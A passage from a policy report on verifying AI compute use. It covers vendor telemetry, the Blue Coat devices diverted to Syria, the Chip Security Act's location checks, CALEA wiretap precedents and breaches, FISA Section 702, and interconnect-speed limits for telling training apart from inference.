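Another proposal, from May 2026, would make telephone companies investigate one another in the same way. They would have to collect detailed information from any company sending them calls, verify it, monitor the traffic, and refuse service to any likely source of illegal calls. The National Law Review describes this as a shift from flexible principles to a "far more prescriptive" system.

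### Have illegal calls fallen?

The FCC says its removals have been effective at taking bad filings out of the database, which is different from reducing illegal calls. A removed company may have carried millions of calls or hardly any, and its customers may have moved to another. In April 2026 the FCC still received more complaints about illegal calls than about anything else. It put consumers' losses to telephone scams at an estimated $850 million a year, and blamed some illegal calls on originating providers that did too little.

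Even a clear fall in illegal calls would be hard to attribute to customer checks alone, because the FCC introduced digital signatures, call blocking and the database over much the same period. It would help to compare companies that check their customers thoroughly with similar ones that do not. In September, the FCC (2026) proposed a public scorecard of how effectively each company protects consumers from illegal calls, which was a step towards such a comparison.

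## Equipment that reports back to its maker

Telnyx's sign-up checks let fake customers through, and the company caught them later by watching their calls. Equipment makers can also learn about a customer after the sale, because many products send telemetry to the maker over the internet. In 2011 an American company was receiving telemetry from devices that had reached Syria despite a US embargo, but it did not check where the telemetry came from.

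### Blue Coat's devices in Syria

Blue Coat Systems, a Californian company, made devices that let the owner of a network block websites and record who visited them. It sold the devices in the Middle East through Computerlinks FZCO, a distributor in Dubai whose contract required it to name the end user in every order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Computerlinks FZCO* describes three purchases for which the distributor gave a false customer name. Computerlinks ordered eight devices in October 2010 and six more in December, supposedly for Iraq's telecoms ministry, and five in May 2011, supposedly for an internet provider in Afghanistan. All 19 went to Syria, and Computerlinks knew this because the shipping documents named Syria and a payment was wired from there.

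The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Aiman Ammar, Rashid Albuni, Engineering Construction & Contracting Co*, issued in 2015 against the buyers, adds a fourth order, for three devices, supposedly for a Turkish marine company. The same buyers also obtained equipment from Brocade, an American network company. Brocade asked who the end user was and was told it was a company in Egypt. Both manufacturers had therefore asked who the end user was, which is the main question in any KYC check, and had received false answers that named four countries in total.

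Once installed, the devices automatically sent Blue Coat status messages, or "heartbeats". Blue Coat told The Wall Street Journal that it did not monitor where these came from. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, found a similar statement about software updates surprising, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US company admits its technology has been used by Syrian government* (2011). People familiar with the company said its export checks focused on buyers before a sale.

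Outsiders found the devices instead. The activist group Telecomix got into unsecured Syrian servers and published 54 gigabytes of logs in October 2011. Blue Coat at first denied selling to Syria, but on 29 October it acknowledged that 13 of the 14 devices it had shipped for Iraq were in Syria. Dalek and Senft (2011), of the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, then reported in *Behind Blue Coat* that there were Blue Coat devices at four more Syrian internet addresses. They had recognised the devices from their logout pages and security certificates.

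The logs also contained serial numbers, which can tie a device in use to a particular sale. A notice in the Federal Register (2011) reported that serial numbers matched several devices at Syria's state telecoms company to the December 2010 order.

Blue Coat's figure of 14 matches the first two orders. By October 2011 the company had also shipped the eight devices ordered in May and June, so its count was probably too low. If those eight were also sending heartbeats, a list of the countries the messages came from would have helped to reveal them. Reflets.info, a French investigative site, later reported at least 34 devices in Syria and argued that Blue Coat's update servers must have recorded them.

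Heartbeats could not have prevented the first delivery, which left Dubai in mid-December 2010. But if Blue Coat had checked them in the following months, it could have refused the May and June 2011 orders for eight of the 22 devices.

Blue Coat could not turn the devices off remotely, so it ended their support contracts. In July 2012 Citizen Lab tested whether the devices were still in contact with the company. It visited newly created websites only through a Syrian connection and waited to see whether Blue Coat would add them to its catalogue of websites. After 14 days Blue Coat had not, and several of its own sites were unreachable from Syria. Dalek and Senft's update calls this evidence suggestive but not definitive. If Blue Coat had blocked Syrian traffic, as Dalek and Senft thought possible, it had also given up its easiest way to notice more devices arriving. In a later scan, reported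 in *Some Devices Wander by Mistake*, Citizen Lab found Blue Coat equipment in Syria, Iran and Sudan, all of which were under US sanctions.

Computerlinks agreed in 2013 to pay $2.8 million, which was the legal maximum and twice the value of the goods, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013). It also accepted three outside audits. The buyers' penalty was $7 million, but they had to pay only $250,000 if they kept to the terms for two years.

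Early in 2013, well over a year after the story became public, the buyers were still getting replacement hard drives from an American company for Syria's state telecoms firm. The drives cost about $884 in total, and few suppliers would investigate an order that small. A support service with a record of which machine's drive had failed might have noticed.

The digital-rights group EFF (2013) concluded that companies must identify the actual buyer behind any middlemen. Paperwork is a poor way to do this when the middlemen are lying, and a message from the device itself is one of the few independent checks.

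### What storage systems send now

Support services have become much more detailed since 2011. NetApp and Everpure (formerly Pure Storage) sell complete storage systems and collect readings to predict faults and help customers fix them. Neither collects the files that customers store.

NetApp's service, AutoSupport, is on by default for most systems, according to *Security and privacy of NetApp telemetry data* (Albertson, 2025). Each message includes the system's serial number, software version, logs, and readings of its status and performance. The customer's administrator can turn off the messages, but NetApp notes that the system still collects the information and stores it locally by default. Customers can also keep the service but mask details such as internet addresses and machine names.

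Customers have good reason to leave this reporting on. NetApp says customers who use AutoSupport have 60% fewer of the most serious support cases and get their cases resolved 50% faster. Some of that difference may come from the kind of customer who uses it, but quick access to the readings must help.

Everpure's service, Pure1, sends more frequent readings. According to the company's *Protecting Pure1*, each connected system reports its configuration, performance and storage use every 30 seconds and sends logs every hour. The *Pure1 Terms of Use*, updated in May 2026, state that Everpure receives the reports when the customer enables them. A customer can also run a "Darksite", Everpure's term for a system with this reporting turned off. If the customer registers that system, Everpure can still collect a few details by hand, including the serial number, model and capacity.

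Readings every 30 seconds could be enough to reveal checkpoints. The 14-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example took 7 seconds to write. If each reading is a 30-second average, a burst within one period would appear as about 470 gigabytes a second. If each reading is a snapshot, it would catch only about one burst in four. Everpure and NetApp probably already hold records from customers doing backups, simulations and AI work. With the customers' permission, they could use these records to measure how often training can be correctly identified from storage traffic.

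Location is harder to establish. NetApp says it removed an optional location field from its messages in a recent software version, and that customers now give the location when they register a system for support. This location is self-reported. The internet address a message comes from is independent evidence, but a company may send all its traffic through an office in another country.

Turning off reporting does not always stop all of it. TrueNAS, another storage product, still sends its software version and total capacity after the customer disables usage collection. A firewall can block these reports too, and the product works normally without sending them.

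### Switches and AI chips

Network vendors mostly sell monitoring software that the customer runs, so the readings go to the customer first. Arista's CloudVision continuously collects readings from each switch, including the traffic on its ports. Customers can run it on their own servers or use a version that Arista hosts. Cisco also offers both local and cloud management. Nvidia's UFM does a similar job for InfiniBand networks and normally runs inside the data centre.

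The hosted versions could give a vendor a good view of a training run, because the back-end network carries the gradients exchanged at every step. An operator that wanted privacy would choose the local version. An isolated site can still report some information, though. Under Cisco's licensing system, for example, the operator exports a file listing the software licences in use, then uploads it from a computer with an internet connection.

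Nvidia now offers a monitoring service, called Fleet Intelligence, for the AI chips themselves. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a small software agent on each server, and the agent streams readings to Nvidia's cloud. These cover chip use, memory traffic, power, errors and the condition of the interconnect. daily.dev reports that the service is free to owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

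The service also displays where the chips are, according to TechSpot. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that it infers their location from network readings and system settings, not GPS. This location data should help an honest operator track its own machines, but it is weaker evidence against a dishonest operator, who controls both the network and the settings.

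| Service | What the maker receives | Who can stop it | What an isolated site sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetApp AutoSupport | Serial number, configuration, performance and logs | The customer's administrator; on by default for most systems | Nothing, but the system keeps its own records |
| Everpure Pure1 | Configuration, performance and storage use every 30 seconds; logs every hour | The customer | Nothing automatically; registration by hand is optional |
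| Nvidia Fleet Intelligence | Chip use, power, errors, settings and estimated location | The customer, who must first install it | Nothing |

Of these services, Nvidia's comes closest to usage reporting. An authority that knew how many chips were running, for how long and how heavily, could estimate the total computing done. The service is also initially aimed at companies that manage their own infrastructure and so don't appear in cloud providers' records. But it is voluntary, and a company hiding a training run would have no reason to install it.

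### Location checks before Congress

The main US proposal to make location checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported or transferred abroad, within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

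The bill does not require chips to report their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and location signals ("pings") from the chips. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that inspections need only be "periodic". An operator who knew when the inspectors were coming could move the evidence beforehand.

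A location check of this kind can use the time a message takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this to show that a chip is not in Shanghai, but could not determine whether it is in Singapore or Malaysia.

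Industry has disagreed about whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing.

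The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill. By October 2026 the full House had passed its version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Rehman expected the final text that month. If the act became law in December 2026 with its one-year deadline intact, the department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

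The committee's text concerns chips, so it would not require makers of ordinary switches or storage systems to check anything. Some of them already have part of the technology for such checks. Everpure gives each system its own certificate, and the system and Everpure's servers verify each other before the system sends any report. In principle, Everpure could time that exchange to estimate how far the system is from its servers, provided nobody had copied the system's key to another machine.

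### From support data to usage reports

A government could build a reporting duty on these services, but it would need legal authority as well as the data, which customers supply to get technical support. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can demand records from an American company when it investigates an export. But a standing duty to report on every customer, including those whose equipment never leaves the country, would probably need a new law.

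Everpure's terms suggest two ways a law could give a regulator access to equipment reports. The terms give Everpure the rights to the reports, so a law could require the company to pass on certain readings. They also let the customer send the reports to a third party, so a law could instead require large operators to send the regulator a copy. Under the second method, vendors would not have to inform on their customers, but the regulator would have to be sure that the operator had not edited the copy.

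The law would also have to require someone to check the data. The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025 required exporters to tell the department if they obtained credible information that a chip had been moved, diverted or tampered with. Requiring companies to report only what they happen to learn can encourage them to learn less. Blue Coat would have had little to report under such a rule, because it never checked where its heartbeats came from.

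NetApp sends a large bundle of logs, while Everpure sends short updates twice a minute. A regulator could not easily compare them and would not need most of what they contain. A short report in a common format could give each device's serial number, model, buyer and declared country, along with the country and date of its last connection. Reports on storage could add the total data written. Storage and network readings would not measure computing power, so a regulator that wanted to know actual usage would still need readings from the chips or the operator.

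**Authentication.** Everpure's certificates help to show which device sent a report, but they do not prove that its readings are accurate. Nvidia's service can also cryptographically verify the integrity of its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but the service's agent runs on the operator's own servers. For reports to be reliable even if the operator is dishonest, the device would need to sign the readings itself, using a key the operator could not extract.

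**Retention.** NetApp keeps raw AutoSupport messages for seven years, though customers can ask it to delete them at any time. Everpure shows customers about 35 days of performance history and 13 months of storage use, and keeps some information indefinitely for its own research. That performance history would be too short to cover the 55 days of Solar Open's training that Lablup recorded. A law would have to set a minimum retention period for the fields needed for oversight and stop customers from deleting them early.

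### Trust, secrecy and the off switch

The best argument for using data that vendors already collect is that it would take very little extra work. Everpure and NetApp already have the connections and databases to compare each device's country with the one on its order. A daily record of how busy a developer's machines are is much more sensitive, because a competitor could use it to estimate when a new model would be ready or how quickly a cloud company was filling its data centres.

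Vendors cannot promise that such records will stay private. Everpure's *Unauthorized Access to Telemetry Information* describes how an outsider got into a store of the company's telemetry, which held company names, usernames and email addresses but no storage-system passwords or customer files. A government database combining readings from many vendors would be a more attractive target, which is a good reason to collect only a few fields and to keep detailed readings with the vendor unless an investigation needs them.

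Foreign governments also worry that equipment that reports to an American company reports to the American government too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that they did. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia also says its monitoring service has no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors and cannot change a chip's settings. Publishing the agent's code lets customers check at least that part of the claim.

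A compulsory American reporting scheme would make these fears more reasonable. NetApp sends AutoSupport data to data centres in the United States, where American authorities could reach it without asking the customer's government. NetApp lets only US citizens working in the United States see telemetry from systems the US government owns. Other governments could fairly ask for the same protection, or buy from a supplier in their own country.

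The easiest response to any of these worries is to disconnect. Broadcom's *Disable AutoSupport on NetApp storage arrays* explains how to turn the service off and notes that users at secure sites may not want the messages to leave. Military sites and banks have ordinary reasons to do this, so a lack of messages is weak evidence of wrongdoing. NetApp also warns that messages may be missing because the system is set up incorrectly or a network is blocking them. The largest cloud companies often build their own storage and run their own switch software, so they would have few vendor reports to turn off.

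If vendors had to forward detailed usage, the customers with the most to hide would probably be the first to disconnect. Others might follow out of caution, and vendors would lose readings they need for support. A rule limited to serial numbers and countries would give customers less reason to disconnect. For disconnected equipment, the regulator could accept a signed file once a quarter, much like Cisco's licence files, and visit a sample of sites to check the serial numbers. Vendors would also have to list large systems that had never reported or had stopped reporting. Someone could then telephone the supposed buyer of a big order, for example a telecoms ministry in Baghdad, to ask whether it had arrived.

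## Wiretap access built into telephone equipment

Everpure and NetApp built their reporting services because customers wanted quicker support, but US law requires makers of telephone equipment to supply the features that let police tap a call. That law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), is the closest precedent for making network vendors build oversight into their products. Intruders have since shown that such features can be exploited.

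### Who has to do what

Police used to tap a telephone by attaching equipment to the suspect's line. By the early 1990s digital switches, mobile phones and call forwarding were making this unreliable, so Congress required telephone companies to keep their networks tappable. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) lists four capabilities that section 103 of the Act requires of a carrier, meaning a company that carries communications for the public:

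- intercepting a subscriber's communications
- providing call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled, if the carrier can reasonably get it
- delivering both to the government
- doing this unobtrusively, without exposing other people's communications or the investigation.

Section 103 requires the carrier to be able to isolate the target's communications "to the exclusion of any other communications". The police cannot activate a tap by themselves, because the carrier needs a court order or other lawful authorisation and one of its employees must take part. The section also does not let the police dictate or veto the design of a network.

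Section 106 of the Act requires carriers to consult the makers of their switches and transmission equipment. The makers must provide whatever features the carriers need to comply, "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge". Companies that sell support services to carriers have the same duty. The Act relies on manufacturers' control over the design of their equipment. They do not have to investigate their customers, and they receive none of the intercepted calls.

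The main duty is on the carrier, so a carrier cannot avoid it by changing suppliers. A similar law for AI data centres would put the main duty on operators, so it would bind the large cloud companies that design their own switches. A supporting duty on Arista, Cisco and Nvidia would mainly help smaller operators, who can comply only if someone sells them suitable equipment.

### Standards and money

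A carrier or manufacturer that follows a published industry standard counts as complying with CALEA, a protection known as a safe harbour. The FCC's *Assistance capability requirements* (2021) gives the example of J-STD-025, an American standard for delivering intercepted communications to the police. A switch maker can look up what CALEA requires, whereas Telnyx complained that it could not tell which customer checks the FCC expected.

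Under section 107, the lack of a standard does not excuse a failure to comply. Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can ask the FCC to write a better one, which must protect privacy and keep costs down for households.

The first standard, J-STD-025, led to a long dispute. The industry published it in December 1997, less than a year before the original deadline for compliance. The FBI said it left out features investigators needed, while civil liberties groups said it gave investigators too much, including the location of mobile phones. The FCC postponed the deadline to June 2000 and ordered several additions. A court rejected some of these, and the FCC did not finish reconsidering them until 2002, eight years after Congress passed the Act.

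AI networks change much faster than that. A standard for them would be more likely to keep up if it covered only a few readings that switches already take, such as the amount of data passing through each port.

Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers adapt equipment they had installed by the start of 1995. The FBI used much of the money to buy software licences directly from switch makers, so that carriers could get the software free. This made sense because a few manufacturers supplied many carriers. For newer equipment, carriers generally pay for compliance themselves, though they can ask the FCC to find that it is not reasonably achievable. A court can fine a carrier or a manufacturer up to $10,000 a day for disobeying an order to comply.

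AI companies could fairly easily bear the same division of costs. The $500 million for the national telephone network is about 1.3% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building a one-gigawatt data centre. Even if inflation has more than doubled that sum since 1994, it would be only about 3%. A government could pay a few switch vendors to write the software for existing networks and leave operators to pay for the feature in new ones.

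### From telephone lines to the internet

The Act's definition of a carrier includes providers of any service that the FCC finds has replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service, if covering them is in the public interest. According to the FCC, it used this provision in 2005 to extend CALEA to broadband companies that run their own networks and internet calling services that connect to ordinary telephone numbers. Their equipment suppliers then had to support them. Cisco, for example, has offered interception features in its routers for carriers since the early 2000s.

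However, CALEA excludes private networks. The back-end network in an AI data centre carries data between one operator's own servers, so the FCC would have trouble bringing it under the Act by reinterpreting the word "carrier" again. A duty to measure AI traffic would almost certainly need a new law, even though Cisco sells equipment for both carrier and private networks.

### The Athens taps

In March 2005 Vodafone Greece learned that someone had been tapping about 100 mobile phones on its network since around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004. The victims included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, ministers, senior military officers and other officials.

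Ericsson supplied the switches and had built interception functions into their software for countries that require them. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing police wiretaps, but the switches still contained the software that copies calls. The intruders activated this software with a program of their own, and copies of the victims' calls went to a group of prepaid mobile phones.

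Without the management program, Vodafone had no list of authorised taps to compare with the taps that were running. It found the intrusion only by accident, after some text messages failed to arrive and Ericsson investigated the fault. Vodafone removed the intruders' program within days, which made them much harder to trace. A Greek regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million.

The interception function endangered a customer that had no use for it. AI switch vendors could create the same problem if they include an American monitoring feature in the software they sell worldwide. They could reduce the risk by supplying the feature as a separate program, only to operators who need it, and by giving those operators an independent way to check whether it is running. This would be less convenient for vendors, who would have to maintain two versions.

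### What the Salt Typhoon hackers reached

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. Its intrusions into American telecoms companies became public in September 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the group broke into at least nine companies over two years and reached the systems these companies use to answer legal requests for access.

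The FBI (2025) has confirmed that the hackers stole call records and a limited number of private communications, and copied "select information subject to court-ordered US law enforcement requests". The Congressional Research Service is more cautious about the wiretap systems, noting that the government has not disclosed which systems the hackers targeted. Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers may have been looking for surveillance programmes under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs spying on foreign targets from inside the United States.

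None of these accounts establishes that the hackers used the interception features to tap calls, as the intruders in Greece did. The hackers do not seem to have got in through those features either, since the FCC says they exploited publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. CALEA probably gave them something more valuable to find once inside, because wiretap records can show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the Americans have noticed.

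The government's own records are also a target. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in an unclassified system that holds records of whom surveillance targets communicate with, but not what they say. The intrusion exposed the targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), though Nextgov/FCW could not confirm a reported link to China. Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) adds that the system contains personal information about people under investigation. The attackers got in through the vendor infrastructure of a commercial internet provider, according to the notice to Congress quoted in TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’*.

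A regulator collecting data on AI clusters would have to protect both ends in the same way, which strengthens the case for keeping detailed readings out of its database.

### The FCC changes its mind about security

Section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to ensure that interception within their "switching premises" happens only with proper authorisation. In January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that the section made carriers responsible for preventing all unauthorised interception on their networks. It said they were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in. The FCC also proposed requiring a much wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies, to prepare and carry out cybersecurity plans.

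Three trade groups asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and on 20 November 2025 it did so by two votes to one. The FCC now argues that section 105 covers live interception on the switching premises, not data stored elsewhere in the network. It also says that it can enforce only the rules it has adopted under CALEA, and that the power to enforce the Act itself appears to belong to the courts.

The new majority also thought the ruling would do little for security, because it set one vague standard for every company. It preferred voluntary measures, and pointed out that carriers had agreed to fix known flaws faster and share more information about attacks. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), signed by three industry groups, said the decision would help companies respond quickly to new threats. Commissioner Anna Gomez disagreed, arguing in *Statement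 of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses.

The majority's reading of section 105 is plausible, since the section is limited to switching premises, but the majority's case for voluntary measures is weaker. According to the same order, the hackers used flaws that were already public, some of which attackers were still exploiting. Carriers therefore had a chance to fix at least some of them without being told to.

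CALEA requires carriers to build access into their networks but gives them a much narrower duty to protect it. A law on AI data centres could avoid this gap by requiring protection along the whole route that readings take, from the switch to the regulator's database. It could also require vendors to keep issuing security updates for the monitoring feature for as long as operators have to use it.

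### The 2024 definition of a service provider

Another surveillance law came to cover data centres in 2024. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government make "electronic communication service providers" help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In 2023 a court ruled that one company was not such a provider. The published ruling withheld the company's name, but The Intercept (2024) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen later revealed the company was a data centre.

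In April 2024, Congress expanded the definition to cover any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, rather than adding only data centres. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the exceptions: homes, restaurants, community facilities and public accommodation such as hotels.

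This wording could cover some data-centre suppliers. A company that maintains storage systems provides a service and has access to equipment that may hold communications. A company that only sells switches could more easily argue that it is not a service provider. Goitein (2026), a critic of the law, told Congress that it covered a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only against the type of company in the court case. Senator Ron Wyden said the promise was worthless because it would not bind later administrations, or even the one that made it. Senator Mark Warner, who had backed the bill, later that year proposed narrowing the definition, but congressional negotiators left the change out of the annual defence bill, The Intercept reported.

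Section 702 then lapsed, along with the definition. It was originally due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it to 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain binding on companies until they expire, and that companies obeying them keep their protection from lawsuits. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) says the surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

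One bill before Congress would bring section 702 back unchanged, while another would narrow the definition and require a warrant to search for Americans' communications. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach a renewal to this year's defence bill. The defence bill may also carry the Chip Security Act. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) described the law as still lapsed on 4 December.

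Section 702 was for foreign intelligence, so the government could not have used it just to count AI chips. But it affects how foreign customers would see an American monitoring scheme. Even if a vendor truthfully said that its AI reports contain only traffic totals, a customer in Frankfurt could still worry about a secret order to collect more. A law could help by listing the readings that vendors may send and forbidding other agencies from using the connection.

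### Tapping a suspect and measuring an industry

A wiretap feature stays off until a judge names a target. Such a feature would be of little use for finding undeclared training runs, because the authority looking for them does not yet know whom to suspect. It would have to measure every large data centre, or a random sample of them.

Section 702 is closer to AI oversight in this respect, because the court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time rather than approving each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. A court or independent body could approve the procedures for measuring AI data centres, including who may see the results. The readings would be far less personal than telephone calls. However, prompts and answers crossing an inference cluster can be as private as any call, which is a good reason to measure only totals.

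Section 702 also shows that people find other uses for data once the government has it. The programme targets foreigners, but the FBI searched its results for Americans' communications 119,383 times in 2022. The number had fallen to 7,413 by 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Tighter approval procedures, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, probably explain part of the drop. In an AI scheme, tax officials or trade negotiators might well want to know how busy a company's machines are, so the law should specify in advance whether they can ask.

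A bigger problem with the analogy is that some AI developers operate their own equipment. A telephone company usually has no stake in a suspect's calls, so the government can trust it to run the tap. A cloud company renting chips to a developer is in a similar position. But when Meta trains a model on its own cluster, it is both the carrier and the subscriber. If one of its employees had to activate the monitoring, as CALEA requires for a tap, the company could refuse or activate only part of it.

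For these clusters, vendors would have to do more than section 106 requires of telephone equipment makers. The switch would need to sign its own readings, as storage systems would for reliable usage reports. Someone would also have to check that the operator had not left other switches out, and the vendor's order records could help. An operator that designs its own switches would need an outside inspector or an independent supplier for the part that signs the readings.

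CALEA's idea of a narrow interface is more useful, but an interface for AI oversight could be much narrower. A wiretap feature has to copy conversations, so anyone who takes control of it can copy them too. If a similar feature in a data centre could copy model weights, a thief who took control of it could steal the model. The weights of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example take up 2 terabytes, and a single 400-gigabit port could send them out in 40 seconds.

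Traffic totals need very little capacity. Suppose each of the roughly 6,600 back-end switches in Meta's cluster has 64 ports, and each port reports one 8-byte number a minute:

- Data per minute: 6,600 × 64 × 8 bytes = about 3.4 megabytes
- Time to send 2 terabytes at that rate: about 590,000 minutes, or 410 days

A reporting link with a physical limit near this speed would be a very poor way to steal the model, even if an intruder controlled everything behind it. The link should also carry data in one direction only, so that nobody could use it to send commands to the switches. Some proposed network taps also limit what the verifier can learn. But the Greek intruders got in through the switch software rather than the link to the police, so operators would still have to protect the switches.

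## Limits on interconnect speed

Slow links between AI chips could make a model hard to train, just as a slow reporting link would make one hard to steal. A government could therefore let an operator have many chips but not the fast connections needed to use them together. The United States tried a mild version of this in its first export rule for AI chips. Researchers have since proposed limits thousands of times lower, and in 2026 they began to test them.

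### The 2022 speed threshold

The US export rule of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it had about as much computing power as Nvidia's A100 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia could therefore still sell chips in China that kept the computing power but had slower links. Its A800, designed for China, was an A100 that exchanged 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 was a version of the newer H100 that exchanged 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

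In October 2023 the United States dropped the speed criterion and began judging chips by computing power instead, as the November 2026 rule on rented chips also does. But Chinese companies had already bought H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, a model with 671 billion parameters released in December 2024.

DeepSeek's success shows that 400 gigabytes a second is enough to train a large and capable model. It is weak evidence about much lower limits, partly because the threshold hardly affected the connections between servers. A 400-gigabit network port, like those in the cluster that trained Solar Open, carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the threshold mattered mainly for the short links inside a server.

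The 2022 threshold would be a bigger handicap today. Nvidia lists a link speed of 1,800 gigabytes a second for each chip in its GB300 NVL72, a 72-chip rack. A chip just under the threshold would have less than a third of that speed, though DeepSeek's experience suggests that a good engineering team could still train models on it.

### Small groups of chips

The later proposal keeps the links between neighbouring chips fast and slows their connections to everything else. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, trace it to the "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues described in 2024, a small set of chips that have fast links to each other but that the operator cannot easily connect to other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a set of 128 chips with enough outside bandwidth for the text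 that users send and receive, but not for gradients.

Limits on interconnect speed would mainly be used to check a promise that a data centre is running finished models rather than training new ones. Demand for such checks has grown. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds some of these tools.

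A large model may need dozens of chips, or even a few hundred, to hold and run one copy. Those chips need fast links to each other whether they are training or answering users. Links between copies matter much more in training, because the copies have to combine their gradients at every step. Copies that answer users don't need to exchange data, so an operator can disconnect them from one another without slowing them much.

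To check a limit on interconnect speed, a verifier would need physical access to the site, but would not need to see the operator's code or read the network traffic. Some other proposals use network taps that do read the traffic.

### How much data each task moves

Sarbakysh and Moskvin work through the numbers for DeepSeek's R1, which has the same 671 billion parameters as V3. They assume that each gradient takes 2 bytes, that a group of chips sends and receives a full set in every training step, and that a step takes 10 seconds:

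- Size of the gradients: 671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.342 terabytes
- Sent and received in each step: 2 × 1.342 = 2.684 terabytes
- Average rate: 2.684 terabytes ÷ 10 seconds = about 270 gigabytes a second

They round this down to 10^11 bytes a second. For inference, they assume that each chip can process about 10,000 tokens a second and that a token takes 2 bytes:

- Average rate for 72 chips: 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 megabytes a second

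That is about 10^6 bytes a second, so training needs roughly 100,000 times as much communication. These inputs are approximate, but the gap would remain even if several were wrong by a factor of ten.

The calculation also shows that a limit would have to be far below normal network speeds to prevent a training run. Meta's back-end network gives each chip 800 gigabits a second, or 7.2 terabytes a second in each direction for 72 chips. The gradients in the example would use less than 2% of that on average. Operators buy so much capacity because the gradients arrive in bursts and expensive chips sit idle until they arrive. Halving the network's speed would inconvenience a developer but would not prevent a training run.

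Removing the back-end network would not be enough either without a limit on the front-end network. Meta's separate front-end network provides 200 gigabits a second for each chip, or 1.8 terabytes a second for 72 chips, which is more than 13 times the average rate needed to send the gradients.

### A test with four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two rented servers with two A100 chips each, connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They put a small monitoring program on each server and recorded the traffic while the chips did different kinds of work.

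Training two language models produced average traffic of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between servers. A 70-billion-parameter model answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks near 700 kilobytes a second when the system received one request every two seconds. Each video took much more computing to generate, so bursts were further apart and traffic was lower.

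Based on these results, they chose a limit of 1 megabyte a second, with a separate alert if the total passed 2 gigabytes in an hour. One of the ordinary training runs moved more than 10 terabytes. Sending 10 terabytes takes about 83 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second and almost four months at 1 megabyte a second.

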